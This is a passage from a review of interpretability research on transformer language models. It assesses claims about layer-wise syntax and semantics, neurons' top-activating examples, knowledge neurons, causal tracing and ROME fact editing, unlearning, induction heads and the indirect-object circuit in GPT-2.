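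The weights on tokens were much steadier. At usually every layer, the probe drew on the verb or its ending for tense and on the subject noun for the subject's number. Tree depth was the exception, with the probe drawing on prepositions mostly around layer 3 and on nouns around layer 7. The classical pipeline handles all parts of speech in one stage, so this too is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer handles one stage.

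GridLoc has its own weakness, because it treats learned attention weights as a measure of importance. Niu and colleagues justify this by citing Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, but those studies offer at best qualified support. The centre of gravity similarly relies on learned weights. The finding that layers fail to separate syntax from semantics doesn't depend on this assumption, because it also appears in Jawahar's accuracy scores.

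The 20 seeds also varied only the probe and left BERT unchanged, so the experiment can't show whether a BERT trained from scratch with another seed would have the same layout. Hao and Linzen's edits to grammatical number worked similarly in 25 separately trained BERTs, but that result concerns a single property, not the order of tasks across layers.

### Newer models

The studies that proposed the pipeline and those that challenged it all used BERT, which is typical of the field. In a 2026 review of 337 articles on grammar in transformer language models, BERT and its variants account for 58% of the data points. The reviewers also found that the field concentrates too much on English and on properties that are easy to study, such as part of speech and agreement. Models did well on those properties, but their results were weaker and more variable where grammar interacts with meaning, such as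 in working out what "himself" can refer to. A pipeline claim needs evidence from these harder cases.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed a wider range of models, 25 in all, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. They probed for a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They covered six languages but did not test every model in each.

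Linear probes usually identified the lemma with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers and less accurately in later ones. Among the English results, lemma accuracy fell most in DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, from about 90% to 30%. Accuracy on inflection stayed between 90% and 100% at almost every layer. Similar patterns appeared in models of very different sizes and in all six languages.

Li and Subramani also ran control tasks like those of Hewitt and Liang. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages, but close to zero for lemmas, which they interpret as a sign that models memorise lemmas. The control task is a poor test here, because predicting a lemma, like the control task itself, means attaching a fixed label to each word. It is also unclear how much lemma information the upper layers lose, because in their 2025 text they report in one place that a more flexible probe recovers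 lemmas better than a linear one, and in another that it does worse.

The 2025 version presents the results as support for a hierarchical view of transformers in general. The early peak for lemmas fits the idea that surface properties are easiest to read near the input. But inflection has no particular location, and studying these two properties doesn't show whether parsing comes before semantic roles or coreference. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Li and Subramani draw the narrower and better-supported conclusion that models keep inflection available throughout while word identity weakens with depth.

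Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, looked more directly at meaning. They used 58 measures of English words, most of them from human ratings or experiments, including how pleasant a word is, how concrete, and how early in life people learn it. They probed for these in ten models, five of them similar in design to BERT and five that generate text, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They obtained each word's hidden state in three ways:

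- from the word alone
- from the word inside the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?"
- from an average over 50 ordinary sentences that contain the word

The choice of method changed where the information seemed to be. With words alone, the scores varied more between layers and peaked later than with context, where they stayed at 80–90% of their maximum across large parts of the model. Tikhomirova and Wulff report that switching methods made about as much difference as switching models. A study that uses only one method may therefore find a sharp peak where another method would show flatter scores.

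The relative order was more stable. Measures of how often people use a word tended to peak early, while pleasantness and concreteness peaked later. To compare models, Tikhomirova and Wulff computed a centre of mass for every measure:

centre of mass = Σ (ℓ / L) · d_ℓ / Σ d_ℓ

Here L is the number of layers and d_ℓ is the probe's selectivity at layer ℓ minus its lowest selectivity at any layer. When hidden states were averaged over 50 sentences, the rank correlation of these positions was above 0.30 for every pair of models and sometimes above 0.70 for models of the same type.

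This is the best evidence that something like the original progression exists in recent models, but it covers only the progression's two ends. The measures all describe single words, so they don't test parsing, and many of them correlate with one another. The formula also has the same flaw as the expected layer, because it places a flat profile near the middle. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that earlier studies may have disagreed partly because they used different models. Most studies that found a gradual progression used models like BERT, while those that found meaning concentrated in the middle layers used models that generate text.

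Other recent work also supports the view that where something appears to be located in a model depends on how one looks for it. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removes layers from models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and finds that the layers that seem important vary with the task, the model and how its answers are scored. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares sentences with the same grammar but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". It finds that the inner layers at least partly represent both syntax and semantics.

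Later work narrowed the claim that BERT's layers follow the classical pipeline. Surface properties are easiest to read from the lower layers, and tasks that came later in classical systems tend to benefit from more layers. But there is no good evidence that BERT has separate layers for syntax and semantics, or that it handles them in a fixed order.

### A neuron's strongest examples

To find out what a neuron does, researchers often run a large collection of text through a model and read the few texts that activate the neuron most strongly. If these have something in common, researchers may take that as the neuron's meaning. The method had worked well on image networks.

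Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried it on the smaller BERT. Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in the final hidden state of the marker that BERT places at the start of each text, a common summary of a whole sentence. (They are therefore not the units of the feed-forward layers.)

The questions from the website Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The model was the same throughout, and someone looking at any one collection alone would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

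They then checked how common this was, using four collections totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern, without knowing whether a set contained top results or random sentences. The top results came from either neurons or random directions, which combine all 768 numbers using arbitrary weights.

| Ten sentences | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
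|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top results for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top results for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns are real, since annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences. But arbitrary directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Across the four collections, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

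An invented example with two-number hidden states shows how this can happen. Let the neuron be the first number:

| Collection | Topic | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | (3, 5) |
| Questions | Chess | (1, 5) |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | (3, −5) |
| Encyclopedia | Rivers | (1, −5) |

Sorting by the first number puts songs at the top of one collection and dated events at the top of the other. The songs and the events activate the neuron equally, though they are far apart in the full space. Because BERT places similar sentences near each other, the top results in almost any direction tend to come from a cluster of similar sentences.

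BERT's hidden states are consistent with this account. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, so each collection occupies its own region. Differences in activation strength don't fully explain the changing labels. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the same neuron's top ten sentences in two collections, the activation ranges overlapped in 38% of cases.

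Some patterns did carry over between collections. A word's frequency steadily rose or fell as a neuron's activation increased in 27.0% of the neuron–word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia collections. In 5.9% of pairs, the frequency moved in the same direction in both, about twice the share expected if the two collections were unrelated. So a few directions may track a concept across different kinds of text, but we can't tell which ones from the top results in one collection.

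The claim that a neuron's top-activating examples reveal the concept it represents did not hold up. These examples show what activates the neuron within one dataset, but the same is true of a random direction in activation space. The experiment that tested the claim was small and covered mainly BERT's last layer, with only an informal look at two others. It leaves open whether the method works better for neurons with a more specific function.

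*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that it does for next-token neurons, which raise the probability of one particular next word. The examples that activated these neurons most came from at least two different parts of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. Ablating an attention head associated with such a neuron also lowered the probability of the neuron's word, more so on prompts where the head had been active. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead if it responds most strongly in only one kind of text. Researchers can test "knowledge neurons", feed-forward neurons that supposedly store individual facts, more directly by editing them.

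## Editing facts to test where they are stored

If a model stores the location of the Space Needle in particular weights, changing those weights should change the location it outputs. Researchers relied on this reasoning when they moved from studying grammar in models to studying facts. Between 2020 and 2022, they made three claims about feed-forward layers: these layers work as memories, a few "knowledge neurons" in them hold each fact, and activation patching shows which layer stores a fact and therefore which layer to edit.

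### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, started from the formula for a feed-forward layer. Leaving out constants, its output for a hidden state x is

FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is the list of neuron i's input weights, vᵢ the list of its output weights, and f a function that turns negative numbers into zero. They call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. The more closely x matches a key, the more of that neuron's value goes into the output. An invented layer with two neurons shows the arithmetic:

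| Neuron | Key | Value | Response to x = (2, 1) | Response to x = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The output is (4, 6) for the first input and (0, 6) for the second, where neuron 2 stays silent.

This only restates the layer's formula, so it is equally true of a network with random weights. But it takes evidence to show that keys detect recognisable patterns in text and that values predict what comes next.

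Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65–80% of the sentence beginnings. In the lower layers, the examples often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

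Only one person labelled each neuron, and the study included no comparison with random directions, which Bolukbasi and colleagues later made for BERT's final hidden states. Given their result, such labels can't establish that each neuron is a separate memory.

The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of words, using the same matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into word probabilities. They then checked whether the top word was the actual next word in the neuron's strongest example. Agreement was close to zero in the first ten layers and rose to 3.5% above them. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but even there it is missing for more than 96% of neurons. (Lower layers may encode words differently, in which case this method can't read them.)

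A layer usually combines many entries rather than looking up one. A typical input activated 10–50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any individual neuron.

More recent work still finds feed-forward neurons interpretable, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). But the claim that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories survives only in a narrower form. The key-value formula is exact, and some upper-layer neurons do link a recognisable pattern to a likely next word, but most of a layer's predictions come from many neurons acting together.

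### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They gave the smaller BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value w̄ and added up how strongly the probability P of the right answer responded along the way:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

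They kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. To remove neurons that respond to wording or grammar, they then kept only those that recurred in a large enough share of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. They started with a threshold of 70% of the prompts and adjusted it until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

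When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.36. Doubling the neurons' activation raised the probability by 31%. Setting the most active neurons to zero instead lowered it by only 1.5%.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the integral in the score works out to

score = P(w̄) − P(0)

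which is the drop in probability from setting that one neuron to zero. They had therefore selected neurons for the very effect that they went on to measure.

Two other results are more independent. In texts collected from the web, the neurons were much more active when the text mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer blanked out (0.485 on average), than when it mentioned only the first (0.019). Subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's vector made BERT give the new answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% for edits to random neurons. But random neurons are a weak baseline, because a neuron that hardly responds to a prompt contributes almost nothing to the output, whatever its value is.

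*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the knowledge neuron method to grammar, using sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where replacing "those" with "that" would be ungrammatical. The method identified one neuron for "these" and "those" with every noun tested, and another for "this" and "that" with most nouns. By several measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and the neurons for both were in the top layers.

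Niu and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism may handle both. Alternatively, the method may find a few neurons for anything that BERT predicts consistently. This is hard to rule out because the procedure adjusts its threshold until only a few neurons remain.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made BERT less likely to predict "two" and "several", as expected of a neuron for grammatical number. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually appears with plural nouns but can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

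Suppressing the neurons had little effect on BERT, reversing at most 5.2% of its choices between the right and wrong word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests on two other models in which such edits produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tested edits to knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. The model preferred the new fact to the old one in 22.2% of cases before the edits and only 28.7% after them.

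Niu and colleagues call the knowledge neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification". They also argue that what the neurons store isn't knowledge at all, but that argument depends partly on how one defines knowledge, while the weak effect of the edits is a problem for the thesis under any definition. The claim that individual neurons hold facts narrowed to one that a few neurons can noticeably affect how likely BERT is to produce a fact.

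### Tracing one fact

Meng and colleagues located facts by layer and token instead of by neuron. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in which the second run uses a damaged version of the same prompt. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every hidden state. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
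2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, each time restoring the saved hidden state at one token and one layer, and record how far the probability recovers.

The effect of a hidden state is then

effect = P(Seattle, state restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run)

If restoring one state brought the probability back to 0.5, its effect would be 0.499, or 54% of what the noise had taken away.

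Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle") in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject when they process its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the position where the model makes its prediction.

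To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by editing one feed-forward layer. ROME treats the layer's output matrix W as a memory that returns a vector v for a key k. This key is the combined activation of all the layer's neurons, so a fact does not need a neuron of its own. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the key k* at the last token of "Space Needle", finds an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

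W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C describes how keys vary together in ordinary text. The new matrix returns exactly v* for k*. For any other key k, the output moves by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by

s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

Suppose for simplicity that we can ignore C and that k* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) has s = 0, so the edit doesn't affect it. A subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) has s = 0.6 and gets 60% of the change.

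ROME worked well on a set of false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled. After editing, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the true one on almost all of the original prompts and on 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to other wordings best when they targeted the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Tracing had identified roughly the same location, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

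### Choosing a layer to edit

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the layers the usual methods edit. The strength of a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with how well an edit to that layer worked, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where a fact is stored, the correlation should have been positive.

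They also calculated how much of the variation in ROME's success each factor explains:

| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Tracing results add almost nothing to predictions of whether a ROME edit will succeed once the edited layer is known. That could be because ROME's success varied so little, with an average score above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when the task imitated tracing by training the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than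 using the tracing results to choose one.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact because information builds up over many layers, and an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect such edits to work. It shows that an edit like ROME's is roughly equivalent to changing a layer's activations along a single direction. A direction that works probably exists in any feed-forward layer that sits between two components exchanging the relevant information, whether or not that layer recalls the fact.

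The problem extends beyond facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found a case in which edits at random locations changed a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore very weak evidence that the model normally stores something in the edited part. This undermines ROME as confirmation of the tracing results, but the results themselves still stand, because Meng and colleagues obtained them without editing any weights.

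Meng and colleagues conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle layers, not that each fact has its own best layer. They described ROME as a tool for understanding storage, not a practical editing method. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of feed-forward layers at the last subject token, but they think it answers a different question from editing. Their results refute the idea that tracing can be used to choose which layer to edit, but leave open whether it correctly describes how information flows through the model.

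### Tracing in other models

Tracing has had mixed results as a description of how models work. Niu and colleagues found that the division between feed-forward layers at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt did not appear when they traced grammatical agreement or many individual facts.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the original pattern, with large effects in early feed-forward layers. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model, the largest effects came from early attention layers. (The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen, so it isn't a separate confirmation.)

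A second test gave a conflicting result. Choe and colleagues restored a hidden state but kept the early attention outputs at their noisy values. If attention were essential, the effect should have shrunk, but in these models it hardly did. They suspected that this test didn't suppress attention enough, so they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero instead. Attention then mattered more than the feed-forward layers in Qwen. Because they used this third test only after the first two had conflicted, the finding for Qwen is less certain than the one for GPT and Llama.

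The original pattern also appears in a quite different kind of model, the masked diffusion model, which generates text by filling in blanks and can use context from both directions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in these models and again found them in early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token.

Later work narrowed the claim that causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, and so where to edit it. In several model families, tracing shows reasonably well where information about a subject matters on average, but it doesn't identify the best layer for editing a given fact. Editing methods rarely need that information, because a fixed choice of layer works well. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) notes that mainstream methods still edit early feed-forward layers, and cites work by Geva and Meng as the reason.

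### Edits and implied facts

A person who learns that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome will also conclude that it's no longer in Paris, but ROME edits don't spread to related facts in the same way. Meng and colleagues pointed out that the edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

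The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* gives more examples. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 placed the tower there when the prompt named it. When the prompt led up to the tower without naming it, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and when the prompt was about Paris, it still put the Eiffel Tower in that city. This follows from how ROME works, since the model retrieves the new value only with the key for "Eiffel Tower". An edit to where cheese comes from had no effect on the French word "fromage", but it shifted the probabilities for cheddar, feta and gouda, whose keys are presumably more similar to the key for "cheese". The post tried only a few cases, and its results varied with the wording.

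Niu and colleagues tested this more systematically in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. ROME succeeded on 96–100% of the original prompts, but much less often when they reversed the statement or used a synonym. After an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Another of their examples is less convincing. After editing the model to give Rome as the capital of Canada, they counted it as a failure when the model completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which is still true.

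Researchers have also tested whether editing a fact changes the facts it implies. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should give Boston instead of Dublin as the city where he studied. Editing methods passed about 50% of these tests, compared with about 90% of tests that only reworded the edited fact.

These failures show that a ROME edit changes something narrower than a fact in the everyday sense, closer to a link from a particular name to a particular answer. ROME may still be editing the right place, since the model may have learned each direction of a statement, and each of its consequences, separately.

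Newer methods have not solved the problem. *ALOE* (2026) reports that current editors still disturb other facts about the same subject and fail to update facts that the edit implies. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark as evidence that edits can become less reliable with natural questions, free-form answers and many edits in a row.

### Erasing facts from a known location

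Knowing where a fact is stored may matter more for removing it than for overwriting it, because an overwritten fact can remain elsewhere in the model. Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not help with erasing facts, but this could be because tracing identifies the wrong weights. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) finds that edits guided by tracing change a larger share of the weights that turn a retrieved fact into an answer than of the weights that look the fact up. It argues that this makes the edits less robust.

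In ordinary models, nobody can check a proposed location for a fact against the true one. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got around this by deciding in advance where the facts would be stored. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities, of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

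Boglioni and colleagues then tested leading methods for making models forget. These methods mostly stopped the models from revealing the details, but they targeted weights very imprecisely, and attacks could recover the details. When the researchers restricted a simple method to the correct weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks better. Accurate localisation can therefore be useful, at least for erasing. However, their models had an unusually tidy layout, and ordinary training puts no such limits on where a fact can be stored.

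## Retesting the circuits reported in 2022

In 2022, two groups tried to explain, step by step, how a model turns a prompt into a prediction. Researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. They proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to get better at a task from the prompt alone. A group from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small and explained how they complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

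### Completing a repeated sequence

If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers make this guess. Here is what happens with the sequence A B C A:

| Position | Token | Information added by the first head | Does it match the current token, A? |
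|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | yes |
| 3 | C | "B came before" | no |
| 4 (current) | A | "C came before" | no |

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the hidden state of the token after it. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token with this copied information. It finds a match at position 2, attends to that position and raises the probability of B, the token there. The procedure works for any A and B, including random tokens. It needs two layers, and ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads.

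The Anthropic group had worked out this mechanism from the weights of a small model with attention heads but no feed-forward layers. They also saw signs in GPT-2 of a second version, in which the earlier head copies the position of the previous A and the induction head attends one place further on. Larger models were too complicated to analyse this way, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads as heads that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attend to the token that came next last time and make the model more likely to predict it.

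Heads that fit this definition are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found one in each of eight small models. These heads scored 0.87 to 0.98 for attending to the right token, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Ablating the top head significantly reduced copying in three of the models but had weak effects in the GPT-2 family. A model may have several such heads, so removing one is a weak test. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a built-in copying module had 4 and copied better, which suggests that ordinary models develop induction heads because they need some way to copy.

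The first step of the mechanism also develops reliably. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds each. The heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. This timing was very similar across seeds, while their position in the model varied more. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show how they affect the model's output.

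The claim that induction heads complete repeated patterns, the second step of the induction circuit, held up in later tests, including ablation. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) asked models to recall lists in order. Removing heads with high induction scores harmed recall more than removing random heads.

### From copying to in-context learning

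Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in units of log probability. A value of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period.

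This could be a coincidence of timing, so they tried to change when induction heads form. An attention head finds tokens by comparing a list of numbers from the current token with a list from each earlier one, called its key. They altered the keys to

k′ⱼ = a kⱼ + (1 − a) kⱼ₋₁

where the model learns a value between 0 and 1 for a. Each key can now include information about the previous token, so the model no longer needs a separate head for the first step. As predicted, one-layer models now showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier.

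They also removed heads, and in small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. They did not do this in their largest models, but they found induction heads there that matched more abstract patterns. One prompt contained lines like "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colons in such prompts, one head directed about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier positions.

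Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Induction heads account for | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| most in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives the most serious alternative explanation, which is that other mechanisms combining heads from different layers might form in the same period as induction heads and, in large models, could contribute more to in-context learning.

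Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, supplied ablations for larger models. They used few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains several solved examples before the question. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they didn't. In another, the labels depended on the kinds of words in a pair, such as a fruit and an animal. They replaced the outputs of the heads with the highest induction scores by averages, and did the same with random heads from the same layers. With ten examples, accuracy was as follows, in percent, where guessing gets 50:

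| Model and task | Intact | 1% of heads, induction | 1%, random | 3%, induction | 3%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Results on ordinary language tasks were similar. On a task of judging whether a sentence was subjective, removing the 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads with the highest induction scores (about ten heads) cut the benefit of the examples in the prompt by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

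Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. With 1% of heads blocked, Llama's accuracy on the letter task fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. This supports the view that the induction pattern itself matters. But on that task they blocked attention to labels, line breaks and colons, which would also disable a head that collected labels for some other purpose. They acknowledge that removing one mechanism cannot show that it is the only one.

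### Function vector heads

A rival explanation involves heads whose outputs encode the task as a whole, for example "translate into French". Adding these outputs to a model's hidden states, as a "function vector", can make it perform the task without any useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find them, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and calculated

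score = P(right answer, output replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

The top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. However, the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing heads by induction score can also remove some of the function vector mechanism.

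To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while keeping the top 2% of the other. They tested accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it considerably. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

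The result reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank with model size. The disagreement is largely about two abilities that are both called in-context learning. Getting better at predicting a long text depends more on induction heads, and working out a task from a few examples depends more on function vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division using the same kind of exclusion.

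Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function vector heads from their ablations, so ablating those heads may have caused part of the drop they measured. Their letter task also depends on pattern matching more directly than many tasks do.

Induction heads might still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function vector head become an induction head. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

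*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested how much models depend on the copying stage by training them without counting errors on tokens that induction heads could have predicted. The models became much worse at copying and skipped the usual abrupt change, but they could still learn abstract tasks from examples. Few-shot learning therefore does not require the usual burst of induction-head formation, although the models kept some ability to copy.

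Later work narrowed the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The claim holds for small attention-only models. In larger models, induction heads help predict later tokens, but they don't account for most few-shot learning in the ones Yin and Steinhardt tested.

### Finding the indirect object

The sentence about Mary and John has a simple solution, which is to find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using seven types of attention head:

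| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the word after the first "John" | records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | the second "John" | attends to the first "John" and signals a repetition |
| Induction | the second "John" | signals the repetition by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | the last word | passes on the signal and steers name movers away from "John" |
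| Name mover | the last word | attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | the last word | lowers the probability of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | the last word | copies the name if the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output. At each step, they used a form of activation patching that changes only the direct route from one head to a chosen later component. The replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names, none repeated. Surprisingly, the repetition signal mainly conveys the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. The induction heads help produce this signal here, rather than predicting the next token.

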